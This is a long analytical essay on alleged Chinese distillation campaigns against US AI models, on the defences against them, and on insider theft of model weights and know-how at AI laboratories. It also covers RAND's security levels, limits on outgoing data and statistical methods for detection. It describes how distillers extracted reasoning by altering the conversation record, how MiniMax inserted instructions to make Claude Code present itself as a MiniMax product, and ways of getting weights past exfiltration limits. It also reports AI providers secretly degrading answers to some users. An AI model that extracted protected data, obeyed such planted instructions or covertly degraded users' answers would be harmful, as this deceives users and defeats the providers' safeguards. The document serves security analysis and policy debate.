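In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published the U.S. government's most detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of taking billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

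The companies spread their requests across providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that nobody would see a whole campaign. If one route closed, their systems automatically switched to another. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its software development, and inserted instructions to make the tool treat itself as a MiniMax product.

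The agencies suggest several warning signs, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or a subscription with far more traffic than one person could produce. These would help detect shared subscriptions, but an account that makes 26 requests a day would show neither sign. The agencies therefore also want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see.

Three agencies with access to secret intelligence add some weight to the companies' claims, but the section on DeepSeek contains an error or leaves something out. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes models that came out later: Claude 3.7 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

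DeepSeek updated both models after their release, so data from Claude 3.7 could have gone into a later version. That doesn't explain how a campaign that ended in mid-2025 could have used GPT-5. Most likely, the agencies merged evidence from several periods under one date. If so, the list may be a fair record of what DeepSeek used at some point, but it is poor evidence of how the original R1 was made.

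The list for Moonshot has a different problem because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and use. Learning from that model required no fraudulent account. The agencies may have listed every American model they found in Moonshot's training work. Such a list would be useful, but not every entry would be evidence of unauthorised extraction.

### How much the copying explains

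Most of the published counts come from the companies making the accusations. SCSP describes the figures for Claude as providers' allegations without independent verification. Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the figures, because it supports American export controls on advanced chips and argues that distillation makes China's progress look more independent than it is. That interest is a reason to want the underlying records, but it does not make the campaigns improbable.

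Evidence from China confirms the practice of distilling American models and the motive for it, but not the use of fraudulent accounts. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from university experiments into industry. In 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring the answers and training smaller Qwen models on them. The Straits Times cites a former Alibaba engineer who explained that a team could store the answer to one expensive query and reuse it.

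The size of a campaign is a poor guide to its effect, because a small set of well-chosen answers can teach a model a particular skill, while millions of repetitive ones may add little. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were far fewer than Alibaba's 28.8 million, but about 14 times as many as the examples in the Shanghai university's project.

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

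The timing does not fit the American claim very well, because the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed mostly before most of the known distillation. SCSP measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. By its approximate readings, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November. The September advisory dates most of the collection it describes to mid-2025 or later.

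This is not conclusive, because earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and without distillation the gap might have grown much more in 2025. SCSP itself says that convergence does not prove what caused it, and recognises real advances in Chinese engineering.

Kimi K3 is a harder case for those who think distillation matters little. In July 2026, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly using Claude Fable 5 to build it (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). SCSP gives the two models 158 and 163 points. But Fable 5 had been public for only about six weeks at the time of the accusation. Moonshot could have used its answers in the last stages of training, but it must have built most of K3 without them.

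A direct test of how much the copying helped would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American answers, and compare the results. Only the developers have the data to do that. Outside researchers have nothing from the Chinese companies comparable to the East German spy records. Even a Just Security article arguing for sanctions acknowledges that the benefit of a particular campaign is difficult to measure from outside.

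The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, as espionage had tended to displace research in East Germany.

### Beijing's reply and the charge of hypocrisy

U.S. Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to an American official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions, and The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.AI did not immediately respond to a later accusation. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reasons not to discuss its training data.

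Nobody has shown that Beijing directed the campaigns. The September advisory says only that the government was probably aware of them. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but Reuters found none that told companies to distil American models. Several developers have asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. The campaigns look more like the market for foreign technology that Mattis described, with several companies each coordinating its own collectors, than like the Soviet list.

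Critics in the West say American AI companies are complaining about something they did themselves. The companies trained their models on text from the internet, often without asking, and many now face copyright suits. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security responds that the Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts. It adds that the U.S. government has a security interest in keeping advanced capabilities from the Chinese army, whatever the companies have done.

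The difference in method is real but smaller than this answer suggests, because some of the American scraping may also have broken websites' terms. The security argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether the companies did anything wrong. Anthropic warns that a student model can acquire dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards. If a developer publishes such a model's weights, users can remove any safeguards it has. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing them from Z.AI's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, called that model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. Anthropic accuses Z.AI of trying to distil Claude while developing the model, but that does not establish how much of the model's skill came from Claude.

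The charge of hypocrisy therefore bears mostly on how much sympathy the companies deserve. It is a weaker reason to let the copying continue.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* claimed that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The French technology site KultureGeek gives the most detailed account of these methods in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

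One group of changes limits access to Claude's reasoning. Programs that use Claude normally send back the earlier conversation with each new request, and a distiller could alter that record to draw out protected reasoning. With some recent models, accounts opened since 31 August cannot change certain parts of the record. Anthropic also stops older models, which have weaker safeguards, from reading the reasoning of newer ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning.

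Two classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, then look for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic also connects signals from different accounts. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests it blocks, so that repeated attempts cost money.

If a campaign on Alibaba's scale got only a tenth to a hundredth as much from each account, it would need between 250,000 and 2.5 million accounts to collect the same amount. But the percentage refers to reasoning, and a distiller can still learn from final answers. Anthropic also made the measurement itself, on its own service. KultureGeek points out that the fall does not prove the distillers have given up, and that they may be using other providers.

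Defenses against copying also affect honest customers. Anthropic warns on a help page that legitimate programs may need adjustment if they shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. The company has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had often used those routes. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

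Anthropic says the classifiers' false positive rate is below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to individual requests, fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests would be flagged. That may be tolerable when the customer can rephrase the question, but it is harder to defend when the customer is also charged for an answer they never received.

Secret defences raise a more serious problem. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said some safeguards would reduce the model's effectiveness without the user's knowledge. The announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), connects these safeguards with the development of competing models and separates them from the visible measures against distillation, although WinBuzzer (2026) describes them as measures against distillation. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent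 of traffic. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible.

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that AI companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. The Americans had similarly supplied altered goods to the KGB, but the KGB had asked for specific items, while an AI company has to guess which customers are distilling. The agencies also say that distillers check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling might not think to check, and could rely on a worse answer.

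### The obstacle to comparing accounts

If a developer divides its requests among Claude, GPT and Gemini, each provider sees only some of them. Sharing records would help, but American antitrust law limits how competitors may cooperate. If three large AI companies exchanged a list of suspicious customers and all refused to serve them, they might stop a distillation campaign, but they could also use the arrangement to exclude a small rival that had done nothing wrong. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against sharing even when the aim really is to stop distillation.

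Despite this obstacle, Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. In July, Senator Schiff's office (2026) announced a Senate bill that would create a clearer exemption. It would let model developers share information with each other, prohibit them from using that sharing to restrain competition, and let the Attorney General ask a court to stop abuses.

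That seems a sensible compromise, though a customer on a shared list would still need a way to find out and appeal. Without cooperation, better defences at one company may only shift the copying to another. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic has urged other model and cloud companies to adopt similar measures for this reason.

### Washington's response up to December 2026

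In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised that the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

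The September advisory provided some of that information, but penalties came more slowly. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions would be "on the table", as would the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. By mid-October, Zhou found, the government had put no company on that list for distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. (Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military.) David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that the companies' own defences might reduce the need for the government to act.

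The case for penalties is that defences do not remove the incentive to copy. Just Security proposes adding the companies to the Entity List first, then imposing broader sanctions if they do not stop. It acknowledges that Chinese firms have quickly set up new subsidiaries after earlier listings, and that Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Anthropic's October figures, if they are accurate, weaken the argument that technical defences cannot work, but they come from only one company.

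The day before the White House memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 to approve the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, one of several bills in Congress (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), it would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The bill concerns closed-source models, so it would not seem to cover models like gpt-oss-20b (U.S. House of Representatives, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

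The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, considers existing law probably inadequate, but it warned in July that the legislation needed changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. The concern is reasonable, because researchers also send models large numbers of similar prompts. A more modest bill from October would have NIST work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill went to the House science committee.

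Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 5 August. It had the best chance of becoming law quickly. Lawmakers considered adding parts of it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures on AI chips and chip-making equipment. The BLADE Act was not among them. The final text had not yet appeared, so the act's provisions might still have been included separately, but no distillation bill seems to have become law by then. Any that fail to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will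 have to reintroduce them in a House and Senate with Democratic majorities.

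## Theft of weights and know-how from inside AI laboratories

A company that copies a model from its answers has to train its own model and gets only an imitation. An insider could take the laboratory's original weights and its know-how (training methods, code, chip designs and records of failed experiments).

In principle, an operation with many collectors is suited to stealing know-how but not model weights. Each piece of know-how can save a competitor some work on its own. The weights are one very large set of files, and part of the set is of little use. The known cases only partly support this, because in the best-documented thefts of know-how, one insider took a great deal.

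### Why a coordinator would not divide the weights among people

A model produces an answer by passing the question through many layers of calculation, each with its own weights. Someone with nine-tenths of the layers may learn a lot about the model's design but cannot run it properly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten employees each agree to take a tenth of the files, and each runs a 5 percent risk of discovery. If the risks are independent, the chance that the company discovers at least one of them is:

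1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40

If ten people each steal a tenth, catching one of them may ruin the theft, because the other nine parts are nearly worthless without the missing one. Splitting the theft would make sense only if a single thief who took everything had a more than 40 percent chance of being caught. The coordinator would also have to approach ten people, any of whom might tell the security staff.

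If the same ten employees each took know-how on a different subject, the coordinator could expect nine or ten usable shares. Even if the company caught three of the employees before they delivered anything, he might still have seven shares.

The argument is about people, but a thief who controls computers inside the laboratory can split the files across several network connections, or over many days, without involving anyone else.

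The best-known losses of weights seem to have needed only one person each. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 a compressed model from the French company Mistral also appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer. Neither leak came from inside a laboratory, but in both cases one complete copy was enough. Know-how is easier to pick up incidentally. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions, without reaching the systems that held its models.

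### What Linwei Ding copied

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had lived in the United States since 2010, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run AI programs efficiently in Google's data centres, which gave him access to much of what he later took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a second indictment in 2025 raised the number to more than 1,000.

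The files contained specifications for two generations of Google's own AI chips, for its GPU systems, and for the software that assigns work to thousands of chips. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential* also lists a network card that Google designed for its supercomputers. None of this was an AI model, but each part had some value alone, since a company could learn from the network card without having the chips.

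Reports disagree about how many of the pages Ding took contained trade secrets. The Justice Department says more than 2,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026) repeats a Reuters total of about 14,000 pages, of which only 105 contained trade secrets. The figure of 105 is probably the number of documents, because 105 documents of about 20 pages each would come to roughly 2,100 pages. By either count, most of what Ding took was not a trade secret, which suggests that he copied broadly.

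Nobody seems to have given Ding a list of what to copy. A few weeks after the copying began, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding spent that winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large AI models. A document he circulated that November mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding collected the material for his own use, like the engineers in Mattis's account who steal for their own benefit.

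### How Google missed the copying and then found it

Google recorded file transfers to outside storage, and software and analysts regularly checked its records for signs of risk. Instead of uploading the original files, Ding copied their contents into a notes program and made new documents from the notes, which, according to the indictment, helped him avoid immediate detection. He also worked slowly, spreading the collection over time rather than among many people. Five hundred files in 346 days is about ten a week, and 1,000 is about 20. An engineer might easily save that many documents in the course of his work.

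Google first noticed a later, smaller upload, on 2 December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and was not planning to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of Google's information, but he did not mention the earlier files.

That statement was false, and Google could have discovered this from its own records. The Justice Department says Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done it after signing. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

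On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. Its staff searched his network history only after that, and found the uploads 587 days after the first one. They also watched recordings from the entrance to his building and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on days when he was in China. Google's system raised an alert if an employee's badge and login were in different places, but it could not identify who was carrying the badge. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the colleague was an intern and that, according to prosecutors, Ding had asked the intern to scan the badge.

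The most useful clue was Ding's second job, which a system that monitors file transfers does not record. Once Google knew about the job, it could easily recognise the old transfers.

### The verdict and the partial acquittal

After an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

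Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions but left his theft convictions in place. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended this when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

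Some of the prosecutors' most striking evidence came from late 2023, when Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also said he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The ruling seems reasonable on this point, because that application is weak evidence of what Ding intended in 2022. Under the ruling, though, someone who steals first and looks for state support afterwards may be guilty only of theft.

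On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The recommended range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution. The government is appealing the acquittal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

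On 19 October, while the appeals were still pending, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three linked companies, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan. The 2024 indictment describes an agreement from November 2023 in which Ding gave a MiraclePlus affiliate a 7 percent stake in return for capital. The denial and the indictment could both be literally true if the affiliate signed the agreement but never paid.

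### xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li

xAI accuses a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying its secrets in a single day, whereas Ding spread his copying over almost a year. The account below comes from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), and its claims have not been tested at trial.

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of about 20 engineers and had access to components across all of its technology. In the summer of 2025 he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. On 25 July, the day he received the last of the money from the sale, he allegedly copied confidential material from his work laptop to personal storage and tried to hide the traces. He resigned three days later. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything.

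xAI found the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of records from its security software. That was 17 days after the event, far sooner than Google found Ding's first upload. A large transfer on one day is probably easier to notice than ten files a week, though two cases cannot establish this, and Li had already left by then. According to xAI, he admitted the copying in two meetings and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. xAI also claims that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars, which is an interested party's estimate.

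On 2 September 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to temporarily surrender his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. The order was temporary, meant to prevent harm before any final judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) also describes a criminal investigation, and Li's lawyer objected that parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself.

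### Eight employees and one new employer

Later that month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" to get at xAI's secrets (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2025). The alleged scheme is much closer to distributed espionage, with OpenAI as the coordinator and each employee bringing a different share of xAI's know-how.

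Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. The Daily Journal reports that she noted xAI had alleged almost nothing about what OpenAI had done. xAI gave no facts to show that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal, or that xAI's former employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. Lin thought xAI might have a case against "a couple of its former employees", but it had sued only OpenAI.

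xAI tried again with more detail about how OpenAI had recruited Li. In June Lin dismissed the suit a second time, without permission to amend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She considered it routine for an employer to ask a candidate about past projects. If such questions counted as encouraging theft, any employer who asked them could face a lawsuit.

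These rulings concern what xAI alleged, so they do not prove that no secrets were taken. But they correctly identify the weakness in the argument. Eight people leaving one company for the same rival at about the same time could be a sign of coordinated theft, but it could also happen because the rival pays well and is hiring quickly. To distinguish between these explanations, xAI needed evidence that OpenAI had told them what to take, such as a message asking for a particular file.

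Much know-how can also move lawfully when staff change jobs. An engineer who remembers that a certain training method failed will avoid it in his next job, and California generally does not enforce agreements that forbid people to work for a competitor. Courts can order someone to delete a file, but they have no comparable remedy for what he remembers. A laboratory could probably learn a good deal of a rival's know-how by hiring its staff in the ordinary way, without anyone copying anything.

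### North Korean workers under false names

Ding and Li had real careers under their own names, but North Korea has used false or stolen identities to place large numbers of people inside foreign companies as remote IT workers. They usually work from North Korea, China or Russia. An accomplice in the United States receives the laptops employers send and keeps them running at home, so each worker seems to log in from an American address.

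In June 2025 American authorities said they had searched 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. Prosecutors said workers in one scheme had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. A month later a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme had reached 309 American companies and earned about $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies infiltrated in the year to mid-2025. These counts may overlap.

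An average of $55,000 looks like part of a programmer's salary, and the main purpose seems to be to raise money for the North Korean government. But programmers can usually read their employer's code. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some workers had copied companies' code to their personal accounts and that some had threatened to release it unless the company paid. It added that ordinary developers often do this kind of copying too, so copying alone is a poor sign of theft.

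The clearest evidence about AI comes from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors said a worker overseas had opened the company's files without permission in early 2024 and taken technical data, some of it under export control. Such a loss is serious, but it falls far short of the theft of a leading model's weights.

Whether this counts as distributed espionage depends on what happens to the code. The workers share an employer and methods, but if they steal whatever their jobs let them see, and nobody in Pyongyang assigns them subjects or combines the results, they are closer to Moore's bathers with sand on their towels. The laptop farms are still strong evidence connecting the workers. Agents who searched Chapman's house found more than 90 laptops, whose users had appeared to employers to be unrelated staff at unrelated companies.

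### RAND's five levels

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They listed 38 attack vectors, or ways in which someone might steal weights, from bribing an employee to using an unknown flaw in software. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually withstand:

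| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state services |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of those services |

A laboratory could reach level 2 and still have little protection against its own staff. The researchers recommended keeping the weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access and setting up a programme against insider threats. They did not think any company could reach level 5 soon, or without help from government security agencies.

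AI companies have since built on this work. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic has its own standards, and in May 2025 it announced more than 100 security controls for its new model, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The controls were aimed mainly at capable attackers without state backing. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company.

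Anthropic was candid about which attackers it did not claim to stop, but they include the ones who matter most here, such as an employee with privileged access and a foreign sponsor.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are easier to protect because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the laboratory lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the systems that hold the weights, copying the whole file out takes at least 100 days.

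The daily limit on outgoing data has to apply to the total across all connections. If each connection had its own limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief with 50 connections could remove 1,000 gigabytes in two days without exceeding any connection's limit. With a total limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 100 days, however many connections the thief used.

The time needed also depends on how much space each parameter takes up. At two bytes per parameter, the same model takes 200 days to remove. A version compressed to half a byte per parameter would take 50 days and might still work nearly as well. The laboratory also has to send answers to its customers. If an average answer is four kilobytes, 10 gigabytes a day covers only 2.5 million answers, too few for a popular service. The answers therefore need a separate allowance, and the laboratory has to make sure that nothing else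 uses it.

In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic described its limits on outgoing traffic as preliminary and did not give them in gigabytes. Its systems could block traffic when unusual volumes suggested that someone was removing weights. The company expected eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to remove the weights before anyone noticed.

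A limit on network traffic only delays theft, and the delay helps only if someone is looking for the theft. In the 587 days between Ding's first upload and its discovery, a thief who stayed just under 10 gigabytes a day could have removed the terabyte almost six times. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, so the laboratory has to control physical access too.

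The method does almost nothing to stop the theft of know-how. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about six megabytes, less than a thousandth of the daily allowance in this example. Distillers also stay well below the allowance. At four kilobytes per answer, the whole Alibaba campaign against Claude would have come to about 2.6 gigabytes a day.

### What compartmentation and vetting cost

A laboratory can restrict access to its weights without slowing research much, because most researchers only need to run the model, and they can do that through a system that never gives them the weights. Requiring a second person's approval for the few who need to copy the files is a small burden.

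Restricting know-how hinders research much more. Researchers who cannot read about another team's failed experiments will repeat some of them, and colleagues who cannot see a piece of work cannot find its mistakes. xAI had 20 engineers when Li joined, and a company that small can hardly restrict each engineer to one part of its technology and still develop it quickly. This is probably part of the reason Li had such broad access.

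Larger companies have more choice, but the Ding case shows how loose a restriction can be. According to the indictment, Google limited the secrets to employees whose duties related to them. The jury convicted Ding, although his lawyers argued that a wide range of employees and contractors could see many of the documents. Both descriptions of access may be accurate, because many people at a company of Google's size can have related duties.

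The sensible compromise is to protect weights strictly and know-how selectively. A laboratory might restrict access to the few documents that would let a competitor reproduce its most important methods, and leave ordinary research discussion open to its staff. Stolen weights remain usable, but much of the know-how the laboratory would still lose becomes obsolete with the next generation of methods.

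Vetting raises a problem of fairness. Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals, and some managers may conclude that they should look harder at Chinese staff. The think tank MacroPolo found that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Two cases do not justify suspecting so large a group. The China Initiative, which The Wire China connects with a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics, is a further reason for caution. One of those academics, Anming Hu, was acquitted of every charge in 2021, according to LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). Ding claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent from his trial, and the judge rejected the claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

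Vetting by nationality would also miss the North Korean workers, who present themselves as Americans. Laboratories would catch more of them by checking that the person on the video call is the person on the identity card, and that new employees' laptops go to the addresses where they live. These checks would also apply equally to everyone.

Checks on conduct would have worked better against Ding as well. He had an undeclared job at another company, and his first known uploads to a personal account went unexamined for a year and a half. According to xAI, Li copied files shortly before he resigned to join a competitor. A laboratory could review several months of file transfers whenever someone with access to important secrets resigns or is found to have copied something. Such a review on 8 December would have found Ding's earlier uploads before he downloaded the files to his own computer.

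Searching the records of departing staff also has drawbacks. Many of them have copied something harmless, such as a payslip or a sample of their own work, and an investigation is an unpleasant way to spend the last day of a job. If managers decide case by case whose records to search, old suspicions about foreign-born staff can again influence their choices. Applying the same rule to every leaver with the same level of access avoids this, but gives security staff many more records to read.

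## How a pattern is found across many weak signals

A laboratory that reviews every departing employee's records still examines one person at a time. That could expose someone like Ding, who took a great deal, but probably not a hundred people who each took very little. To find those people, an investigator has to combine evidence that would not justify suspecting any one of them. Much of the mathematics for combining it comes from other fields, such as medicine and radio, and it sets limits on what even a very good investigator can do.

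### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose an AI company gives every account a suspicion score, perhaps based on how repetitive its questions are. Honest accounts average zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one, while a distiller's accounts average 0.2. A score of 0.2 is almost no evidence against a single account, because about 42 percent of honest accounts score higher.

Now the company adds up the scores of N such accounts, each of which deviates from normal by d on average. The expected total is N × d. Random variation grows more slowly, because high and low scores partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only √N. The combined score, measured in standard deviations, is therefore:

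N × d ÷ √N = d√N

For 2,500 accounts at 0.2 each, this is 0.2 × 50, or 10. Chance would practically never produce such a total.

However, the company must know which accounts to pool. If the 2,500 accounts are scattered among a million and the company adds up all million scores, the total rises by 500 but its standard deviation is 1,000. The combined score is therefore 0.5, which is unremarkable.

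The formula also assumes that the company knows precisely what is normal. Ker ran into this problem in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* while studying steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files. He imagined police seizing a computer full of pictures, any of which might contain a small part of a hidden message. Tests on single pictures give too many false alarms, so he combined the results from many. In experiments with 14,000 photographs, when a message filled 1 percent of the available space, the combined tests were poor on ten pictures but improved rapidly as he added more.

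On some other kinds of picture, his detector gave slightly high readings even when nothing was there. An error that small hardly matters in a single picture, but over a large batch it adds up just as real evidence does, and the combined test produced many false alarms. The AI company could make the same mistake. If honest programmers naturally repeat themselves and score 0.1 too high, 2,500 of them have a combined score of 5.

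Ker also found that the best way to combine the results depends on how the sender divided the message. Counting the readings above zero works well if he spread the message thinly, but poorly if he packed it into a few pictures. An investigator who does not know how a coordinator divided the work would therefore want more than one test.

### When nobody knows which accounts to pool

Statisticians have a partial answer to the problem of the scattered accounts. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) begins with a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5 percent level, a result that chance alone would produce in one test out of 20. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 significant results on average.

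Tukey's idea, which he called higher criticism, was to ask whether there are more unusual results than chance would give. He used a single cut-off. Donoho and Jin try a whole range of cut-offs and keep the largest value of this quantity:

HC = √n × (F − α) ÷ √(α × (1 − α))

Here n is the number of accounts, α is the share of honest accounts that would pass the cut-off by chance, and F is the share of all accounts that pass it.

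In one of their simulations, 1,000 scores out of a million came from a group that averaged 2.04 standard deviations above normal. The expected numbers at four cut-offs, calculated from the normal distribution, are:

| Cut-off | Honest accounts above it | Collectors above it | HC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,727 | 516 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1,349 | 169 | 4.6 |
| 3.5 | 232 | 72 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 32 | 25 | 4.4 |

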